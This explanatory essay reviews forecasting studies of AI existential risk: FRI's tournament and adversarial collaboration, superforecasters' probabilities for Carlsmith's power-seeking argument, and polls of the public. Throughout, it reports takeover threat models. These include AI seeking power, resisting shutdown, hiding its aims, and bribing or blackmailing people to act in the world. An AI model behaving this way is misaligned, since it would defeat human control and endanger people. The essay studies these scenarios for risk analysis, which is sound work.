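The teams also disagreed about whether people would hand over control to AI. Skeptics saw no reason to give an AI access to nuclear weapons, since launching a missile and its flight take long enough that faster decisions add little. The worried side answered that armed forces already want to respond faster to a suspected attack, and that companies and governments will hand over other critical systems because it is efficient. Skeptics expected regulation if AI became dangerous, but some worried participants doubted that regulation was possible.

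Some arguments were about evidence rather than scenarios. Skeptics noted that AI enthusiasts had long predicted breakthroughs too early. One team replied with limited evidence that skeptics could check, from another forecasting contest where forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

The difficulty of killing the last few thousand people can explain only a little of the gap. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and the experts gave it 25%. Those figures are fairly close, and the two groups disagree more about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity in the first place. The difficulty of reaching remote villages has little bearing on that, and even less on permanent disempowerment, which the tournament didn't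 ask about.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive doesn't explain much of the gap either. The median expert expected it in 2046 and the median superforecaster in 2060, both well before 2100. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor, or had changed the world just as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so persuading a superforecaster that AGI is coming sooner would close only a small part of the gap.

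The groups differed more about how much AI would change the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2–3%. Karger thinks this difference is a key part of the disagreement about risk. A superforecaster who expects society to absorb AI gradually, with regulation keeping pace, can accept that AI will become very capable and still see little danger.

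### How good was the debate?

Karger followed the discussions as they happened. He says some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some, an expert would cite the risk estimates of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, a superforecaster would ask why one philosopher's opinion should count as evidence, and they would get no further. The objection was reasonable, because an opinion without reasons is weak evidence to someone who doesn't already trust its source. People did change their forecasts when somebody pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

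Several participants gave less favorable accounts. One told readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member thought humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. The participant who wrote this had apparently counted as a superforecaster but didn't think they deserved the title. Another recalled people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Feedback on a forecast could take more than a week to arrive, and by then the forecaster had forgotten the details. These few recollections come from people who felt strongly enough to write, so they don't show how common these problems were.

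The fullest account comes from Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, whom Scott Alexander quotes at length on Astral Codex Ten. McCluskey says the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. FRI asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of them, but he would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, and he found that discussion mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks.

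McCluskey's main success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation, and the problem began to look solvable. But he suspects the person had other doubts that never came up. An argument can fully resolve one doubt and still hardly change someone's estimate if they have several others.

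McCluskey also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He met only a small fraction of the participants, and FRI did check people's publications and work history. But Karger admits that recruitment was somewhat ad hoc and that the experts may have been younger than people would expect. If McCluskey's impression is right, it is less surprising that the superforecasters weren't persuaded, since the people trying to persuade them often knew little that the superforecasters couldn't have looked up.

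Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he lowered it to 20–25% after seeing the results. He says McCluskey's account was his strongest reason for not going lower. The disagreement of experts and superforecasters gave him some reason to lower his estimate, but that reason became much weaker when he heard that they relied on arguments he already thought poor.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may explain the experts' figures. FRI's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. A commenter on Hadshar's post suspects that experts were afraid to stray far from that number and that superforecasters were better at resisting it. A participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% suspects that Ord's estimate of 10% came to look like the "doomer" position and that people didn't want to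 sound crazier than that. Both may be right. But everyone had the same list, so anchoring on 5% would also have pulled the superforecasters up, and would more likely have hidden part of the disagreement than created it.

Such effects can be much larger among the public. In FRI's survey, the public's estimates fell by almost six orders of magnitude after people saw examples of rare events. When FRI later removed the smallest examples, several respondents picked the lowest number that remained. As of September 2024, FRI hadn't tried this on superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to thinking about probabilities or about the subject, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

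The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many superforecasters suspected in 2022 that recent progress in AI was hype, and McCluskey says he had little evidence against this that he could put into words. However, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most of them kept their forecasts. Alexander finds this unsurprising, because most participants already expected AGI before 2100 and disagreed about what it would do. The follow-up is weak evidence, though, because it covered only a few people after a few months. Results on the short-run questions don't show which group has better judgment either. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

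Karger says he concluded that persuasion is harder than he had expected, but he also blames the format. Participants wrote to each other on a website, with no scheduled calls and nobody to help a pair find the source of their disagreement. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. For a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them discuss only AI.

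## Why did eight weeks of debate barely move the skeptics?

The follow-up ran through April and May 2023 and fixed much of what participants had disliked about the tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks, 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI discussed whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, came out in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

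### Two hand-picked groups

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had impressed FRI's staff or other participants with their reasoning. For the other group, FRI sought people who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain why. It asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, for names, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of those it chose also had good records on short-run forecasts.

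The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world within decades. Everyone debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other side. On each call, both people had to summarize the other's view and look for questions whose answers might change their minds. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

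The question covered human extinction and one kind of collapse, in which the world's population stays below a million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion (about a hundredth of the 2022 level), for at least a million years.

### Who changed their estimate, and why

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median, start to end | 0.10% to 0.12% | 25% to 20% |
| Mean, start to end | 0.54% to 0.46% | 28.4% to 23.8% |
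| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Number who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Number who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

One more skeptic's change was a last-minute correction of a typo. The gap between the medians, measured in log odds, shrank from 8.4 bits to 7.7.

Each group had only eleven people, so each headline change reflects one participant's revision. The concerned participant who went from 25% to 20% had been pleasantly surprised by how seriously people were taking the risk, as governments and the public started to respond to OpenAI's recent release of GPT-4. The skeptic who went from 0.10% to 0.12% had become less sure how AI would develop, and thought it might prove so useful that people would deploy it where it could do harm.

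News also explains much of the remaining change in the concerned group's estimates. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of policymakers or the public. Another had looked into how often other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and found the record less bleak than expected. Partly because of the forum discussions, one gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. The sixth gave no reason.

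Arguments seem to have had more effect on individual skeptics than on the median. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering that conflict might be more likely while AIs are gaining control over people but aren't yet clearly superior. Another doubled an estimate of 0.1%, partly because they learned how worried some AI developers were. A third raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but later came to expect regulation to slow AI down and finished lower than they had started. The median reflects little of this because the changes went in both directions.

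Experts in other fields don't readily change their minds in adversarial collaborations either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that at least one side's beliefs had shifted, 24% said neither side's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had results from joint studies to consider, while the participants in the AI project had little new evidence beyond the news and each other's arguments.

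### Had they understood each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for why views barely moved: poor engagement, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and different worldviews.

Poor engagement was a popular explanation for the tournament's result, and the new project gives moderate evidence against it. Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended or approved the concerned participants, so the case for doom probably had competent advocates. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. This was a better test of understanding than the one in the tournament, where superforecasters only had to predict the experts' numbers. The concerned participants knew that skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, that doom required many things to go wrong, and that the case for it was mostly theoretical.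 The skeptics knew the concerned group's arguments that nobody can reliably give an AI the intended goals, that progress had been faster than predicted, and that competition tempts developers to be careless.

The skeptics' account of the concerned group's case leaves out the important argument that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that this argument came first on the concerned group's own list. It is also the reverse of the skeptics' own favorite argument. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a position may take more than being able to summarize it, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The concerned group also put in less than half as much time as the skeptics they were supposed to persuade.

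### Short-term and long-term expectations

The groups mostly still disagreed about the danger when they supposed that a particular event had occurred by 2030, which suggests that they didn't disagree mainly about what would happen by then. FRI asked for forecasts on 33 possible near-term cruxes, and learning the answer to one of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

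Skeptics with very low estimates couldn't have expected to move far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already averages out to 0.1%. One skeptic noticed that their own forecast was inconsistent in this way. They thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upward, so they concluded that it was too low and multiplied it by ten. They later raised it again, to one in a million.

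Longer-term expectations explain more. Both groups thought "powerful AI" was very likely by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never".

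The skeptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. They thought that important tasks would still need people after AI had mastered most of them, as had happened with self-driving cars. They expected physical skills to take longer than mental ones, and doubted that an AI could gain much power over the physical world without them. They also saw a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned participants replied that an AI could act through computer systems or people it had bribed or blackmailed, and that AI would speed up its own development.

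The groups also disagreed about whether an advanced AI's goals would give it a reason to kill everyone. Skeptics thought very few of the goals it might have would do so. Concerned participants replied, as the worried side in the tournament had, that people could die as a side effect of an AI's other projects. They added that an AI might kill people because they threatened its control of resources.

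The groups disagree much less when the outcome is broader or the deadline is later. In the table, "severe harm" means that AI causes extinction, halves the world's population, or brings median well-being below 4 out of 10. The last column gives the gap between the groups' odds.

| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 7.7 bits |
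| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 5.5 bits |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 2.7 bits |
| Severe harm within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 0.6 bits |

Broadening the outcome removes about five bits of disagreement, even with the deadline unchanged. But the groups seem to have had different disasters in mind. About 6.5 points of the skeptics' 7.6% for this century come from futures in which most people survive but are miserable, for example under a surveillance state, though adding medians gives only a rough breakdown. The concerned group put only about 3% on such futures, and about 15% on AI causing extinction deliberately or by accident. The thousand-year figures therefore show that both groups take AI seriously as a long-term danger, but not that the skeptics had partly accepted the concerned group's argument.

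### Theory and precedent

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason about the future. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that events seldom follow anyone's theory. Many concerned participants started from the idea that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached new continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it more extraordinary that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

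According to one concerned participant, skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive and multiply those. If extinction needs five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance, its probability is about 0.2%. If survival needs three things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the probability of extinction is about 49%. Neither calculation contains a mistake, and each participant could defend every number in their own. Choosing between them requires knowing what happens if nobody does anything special, which can't be settled by multiplying the probabilities.

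Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Skeptics doubted that such arguments helped much with forecasting. One was wary of thought experiments after discussing many in college, and another thought reality usually overwhelms theory and expected the same here. When FRI asked for the skeptics' best arguments, one concerned participant included among them that long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

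Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this difference means. One said it would count as a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusted such arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only about AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another thought the positions themselves explained the difference. Nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, and no supply chain has ever run without people. A skeptic can simply cite that record, but anyone who predicts a break with it needs a theory of why the future will be different, whatever kind of argument they normally prefer.

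That reply seems to explain why the concerned group used theory, but it doesn't make the theory more reliable. A third commenter accepted the explanation but objected that long, complex arguments about the future are still usually wrong, so a person who wants the truth should usually avoid positions that need them. This is a fair reason to start with a low estimate, but how long to keep it depends on whether anyone can test the argument's steps separately.

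The contrast between theory and precedent is also less sharp than it sounds, because at least some concerned people use base rates and change their minds when the rates change. The extinction of large mammals is a precedent, and the participant who found the record of extinct human species less bleak than expected cut their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%. They dispute which past events AI resembles. FRI would like to know whether people who trust theoretical arguments in this debate also trust them in others, and whether they forecast better or worse, but it couldn't answer either question with this project.

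### Extreme views and a narrow question

Critics object that FRI chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so it is no surprise that they still disagreed at the end. This does limit what we can conclude from the medians. The skeptics' 0.12% isn't a typical superforecaster's estimate, and with only eleven people in each group, different participants could have produced quite different numbers.

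The skeptics had already heard the case for doom in the 2022 tournament and had still given estimates below 1%. This may do more to explain why the gap lasted than selection, which by itself explains only why the gap was large at the start. FRI was trying to persuade people on whom similar arguments had already failed, and someone hearing the arguments for the first time might well respond more.

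Others object to the outcome FRI asked about. One participant says people routinely misread the result, because many skeptics thought AI could be hugely important and only doubted that it would kill everyone. This participant put p(doom) at 20–30% but literal extinction below 5%. FRI's question also counted some collapses, but only ones so extreme that the difference from extinction hardly matters. If an AI seized power permanently and left a few billion people alive, the answer to FRI's question could still be "no". One concerned participant gave a 10% chance to a takeover without extinction.

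Skeptics' comments during the project support this objection. One called a 1% risk high. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. The 0.12% is therefore not proof that superforecasters think AI is safe. Still, the narrow wording can't explain the whole disagreement, since the groups remained far apart on whether AI would kill most people. FRI didn't report a comparable estimate for permanent loss of control by 2100, so nobody knows how far apart they were on that, or whether the debate would have moved them more.

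### The same dispute among podcast guests

An analysis of podcast interviews also suggests that the dispute is mainly about what AI will do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each guest's reasoning into premises, including unstated ones, and sorted them by type. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified where they conflicted. A conflict counted as a root disagreement if settling another conflict wouldn't have resolved it.

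| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value (what is desirable) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder. Forecasts accounted for more than twice their proportional share of the disagreements, and current facts for about half of theirs. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present state of AI and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether good AIs could contain the damage when a bad one fails.

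On this podcast, pessimistic arguments across all AI topics averaged 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47, a statistically significant but small difference. Podcast guests don't have to defend a numerical forecast, though, and superforecasters who do may reason differently.

The method relies heavily on the models' judgment. About three quarters of the guests' conclusions rested on at least one premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but they did not check how the disagreements were sorted.

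Koçak and colleagues think their results match those of the adversarial collaboration, because both trace disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs rather than moral values. The match is only partial, because their scheme has no category for disagreements about how far to trust a theoretical argument, which were prominent in FRI's project. Their results therefore can't confirm or rule out that part of the explanation.

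The results help explain why eight weeks of debate had so little effect. The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about how AI would behave in future decades, which they couldn't look up as they could a current fact. Evidence on that has to come from experiments or events, and in spring 2023 neither side had much of it to show the other.

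## What did superforecasters make of a full argument, premise by premise?

The Forecasting Research Institute's two projects collected estimates of the total risk and then looked for the reasons behind them. In another exercise, superforecasters gave a probability for each step of one written argument for doom, which shows where they stopped agreeing with it.

The argument comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith gives six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each premise is given a probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true.

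1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
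6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Multiplying is valid even if the premises are closely related, because each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true.

Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact number. His central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood. Using low and high guesses for the premises, he got overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, at least double his earlier figure.

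### Where the superforecasters parted from Carlsmith

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, to have superforecasters review the argument and make further forecasts about AGI. Twenty-one of them, including ten labeled as AI experts, answered separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and made their final revisions in May 2023.

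Open Philanthropy had also asked philosophers, AI safety researchers and others to review the argument. Carlsmith lists twelve reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table gives his own figures and the medians for the other groups. The reviewers' medians are based on 10 to 12 answers each, because some reviewers skipped or combined premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
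|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall estimate | – | 3% | 0.3% | 1% |

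The superforecasters' final figures give a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They would therefore have needed little more convincing from an essay on why AI is hard to align.

The fifth premise, disempowerment, lowered the superforecasters' overall estimate the most. They gave it 5%, an eighth of Carlsmith's 40%, while their figures for the fourth and sixth premises were each about two fifths of his. If they had accepted his figure for disempowerment and kept their others, their overall estimate would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%. If they had instead been certain of the first three premises, it would have risen only to 0.5%.

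The disagreement over the sixth premise is partly about values. Carlsmith considers the premise largely an ethical question and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Without that premise, the superforecasters' figures imply a 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070, compared with his 5.4%. The narrow focus on extinction that critics found in the earlier projects can't explain this remaining tenfold gap.

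Individual superforecasters disagreed widely too. In 2022 their estimates of the probability of disempowerment ranged from zero to 70%. The median later fell from 13.5% to 5%, but new people had joined by then, so the drop doesn't prove that discussion changed anyone's mind.

The exercise didn't persuade Carlsmith either, though it made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view. The superforecasters' written arguments had little effect on him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their forecasts on questions decades away.

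### Would people stop it in time?

The reviewers' median probability of disempowerment was ten times the superforecasters' final figure. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and several worked on AI safety, so they weren't a typical audience. Even so, they disagreed sharply with each other. The philosopher David Thorstad put the probability at 0.5%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland put it at 80%.

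A trillion dollars of damage is much less severe than the end of human control. Carlsmith compares it to about six Hurricane Katrinas and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Someone could expect AI to do a trillion dollars of damage and still expect people to recover. Carlsmith accepts that serious failures might lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power.

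Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, makes a detailed case for recovery in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). He argues that the world already contains powerful agents with bad or indifferent aims, such as China and Amazon, and that competition keeps them in check. A rogue AI would have to face other AIs as well as armies, and a navy could stop its shipments of computer chips. He thinks doom requires either one system suddenly leaping far ahead or many systems hiding their aims for years and then failing together.

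Carlsmith replies that no single system has to dominate the others. No one person rules the world, but chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans. AIs might keep each other in check while people fall behind all of them. Many systems could also be misaligned without coordinating, because if nobody knows how to align them, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

This reply seems right about conspiracy, but it doesn't show that people would lose their existing advantages, such as control of armies and chip factories, quickly enough for the premise to come true by 2070.

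Nate Soares of MIRI is much more pessimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he reduces the argument to three premises and gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. He thinks few systems would be capable enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to disempower humanity. He also doubts that governments would respond well to a warning of that size, given how they responded to Covid-19.

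Much of the disagreement about the fifth premise therefore depends on how fast AI's abilities grow. People will probably still be able to shut down the first system that causes a disaster if abilities grow gradually, but they may not be able to if abilities jump.

### How small differences make a tenfold gap

Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises. He gave 25% instead of Carlsmith's 65% for the first, 20% instead of 40% for the fifth, and 50% instead of 95% for the sixth. Carlsmith's figures for these three premises are 2.6, 2 and 1.9 times as high, which makes Carlsmith's total about 10 times Aschenbrenner's 0.5%.

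Smaller differences have the same effect if they are spread over all six premises. Someone who takes about a third off each of Carlsmith's figures gets 44%, 54%, 27%, 44%, 27% and 65%, which also multiply to 0.5%. The two would seem to disagree only mildly on any one premise. If they debated one premise until they agreed, their totals would still differ by a factor of almost seven.

By the same arithmetic, a person needs high confidence in the premises to reach a high estimate. A total of 50% from six premises requires an average of about 89% for each.

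### Does splitting a claim make it look too unlikely?

Yudkowsky thinks that breaking a claim into many steps tends to produce a probability that is much too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver put the chance at about 2%, roughly the chance of six coin flips all landing heads, and Trump won the nomination. Three stages at 50% each would have given 12.5%.

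One mistake is to forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a hospital has three backup generators, each with a 10% chance of failing to start. If the failures are independent, all three fail 0.1% of the time. But if the generators share a fuel tank and the first one fails, bad fuel is a likely cause, so the second might fail 80% of the time and, if it does, the third 95%. The chance that all three fail is then 7.6%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rule find it hard to update far enough when they only imagine the earlier steps happening.

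People may also avoid high probabilities because they sound overconfident. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the idea, notes that prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination in late March 2016. That implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. A forecaster who never goes above 80% on any step can't give a six-step claim more than 26%, or a ten-step claim more than 11%, however strong the evidence.

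Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can still be valid. Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman discusses Yudkowsky's post in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) and answers that his probabilities already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded.

In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defends splitting the claim into premises because leaving it whole can hide how many things have to be true. People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one, even though added detail can only make it less likely. Someone who hears the case for doom as a story might settle on 50% without noticing that this requires near certainty about several disputed steps. Splitting the claim exposes that overconfidence, but the person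 may then overcorrect by giving every step a cautious 50%.

Carlsmith checked his own answer with a three-premise version and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5% again. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to make the versions agree.

The survey also asked superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from the products of their premises. Their median direct estimate was a third of the product of their medians in 2022, but five times the product in 2023, when it was 1%. The 2023 result looks like evidence of the fallacy, but medians are a poor guide here because the product of several medians needn't be close to anyone's own product. If one person gives two premises 10% and 90%, another gives them 50% and 50%, and a third gives them 90% and 10%, both medians are 50% and their product is 25%, although two of the three people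 have a product of 9%.

Most of the superforecasters who gave clear figures in 2022 gave a direct estimate of the total risk close to the product of their probabilities for the premises, but two didn't. One had a product of 0.007% and a direct estimate of 5%, and the other had a product of 0.4% and a direct estimate of 15%. For these two, the premises seem to have left out most of what worried them. The close matches don't show that the method is unbiased, since those forecasters may have got their direct estimates by multiplying.

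The fallacy is most likely to matter for the fifth premise, where the superforecasters gave their lowest figure and had to imagine the most. That premise assumes AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone surprised by this should conclude that safety methods or governments were worse than they had thought, and should expect worse to come. But the damage would also have given governments an enormous warning. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so the 5% may be too low, but it isn't an arithmetic mistake.

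Another commenter on Carlsmith's draft objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster, which seemed like a lot. But people are rightly that confident that most specific disasters won't happen. Like the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, Carlsmith suspects that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he tried to allow for this in his numbers.

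### When there is more than one route

A conclusion can also be true even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith's total leaves out disasters caused by people misusing AI or by AI that does harm without seeking power. He would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises.

The chance that at least one of several independent routes leads to disaster is one minus the product of the chances that each route doesn't. Adding a second route with a 1% chance raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.1% and the superforecasters' product from 0.2% to 1.2%, about a sixfold increase. A skeptic who finds the main argument very improbable may therefore learn more from a different route than from a better defense of the same one, if the new route really deserves 1%.

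Good Judgment also asked about loss of control without dividing the question into steps. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI did arrive by then, losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 2.4%, more than twice their direct estimate for Carlsmith's argument. The later deadline must explain some of the difference, and the lack of steps may explain some too, but the exercise doesn't show how much each contributed.

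Soares thinks Carlsmith has the argument's structure backward. Like the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, he thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive, and he wants people to reconcile a calculation based on that view with Carlsmith's. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that every step to survival is necessary. People might survive even if AGI came soon, for example, or a mediocre research community might solve alignment if it turned out to be easy. Suppose survival seems to need three things, each 50% likely even if the others happen. If all three really are necessary, the chance of survival is 12.5%. If people have a 30% chance of surviving when at least one is missing, the overall chance of survival rises to 39%. So Soares's argument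 for doom is open to the objection he made to Carlsmith's, that the outcome may not need every step on the list.

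## Do single arguments move the public and lecture audiences?

The superforecasters and reviewers who assessed Carlsmith's report read a long argument and had practice at weighing one. Most people encounter the case for AI doom in a headline, a paragraph or a talk. Their estimates of the risk tend to rise a little afterward, but the answer format and the presence of counterarguments can affect those estimates as much as the argument does.

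### Two estimates with a paragraph in between

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls of the American public from 2024, with about 570 respondents in all and 500 in the main poll. Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity developed it. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking.

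In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points from a starting average of 24%. That is about a tenth of a bit, and it might not be a real effect. Roughly 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If each of them had been equally likely to do either, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 7% of the time.

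In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered theirs said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall. The counterarguments, which the page left unanswered, are the most likely explanation for the difference, though the comparison is between separate polls and the first had only 40 people. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, but admitted that this might just reverse the result again.

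The answer format had a large effect too. People answered by dragging a slider, choosing a button for a range, or typing a number. Slider users changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of the recorded changes were not changes of mind. The buttons should have hidden small changes, because one of them covered 5% to 25%, but people switched buttons about as often as they changed a typed number, which surprised AI Impacts. This may mean that many respondents had no settled estimate.

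People who used buttons also started with much lower estimates. Two of the buttons were "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. The median starting estimate of 11% may also come partly from the buttons, because AI Impacts calculated averages by replacing each range with roughly its geometric mean, which is 11% for 5–25%.

### An argument about music

One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the rest, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third most compelling but third from last at raising estimates, where two of the real arguments did worse.

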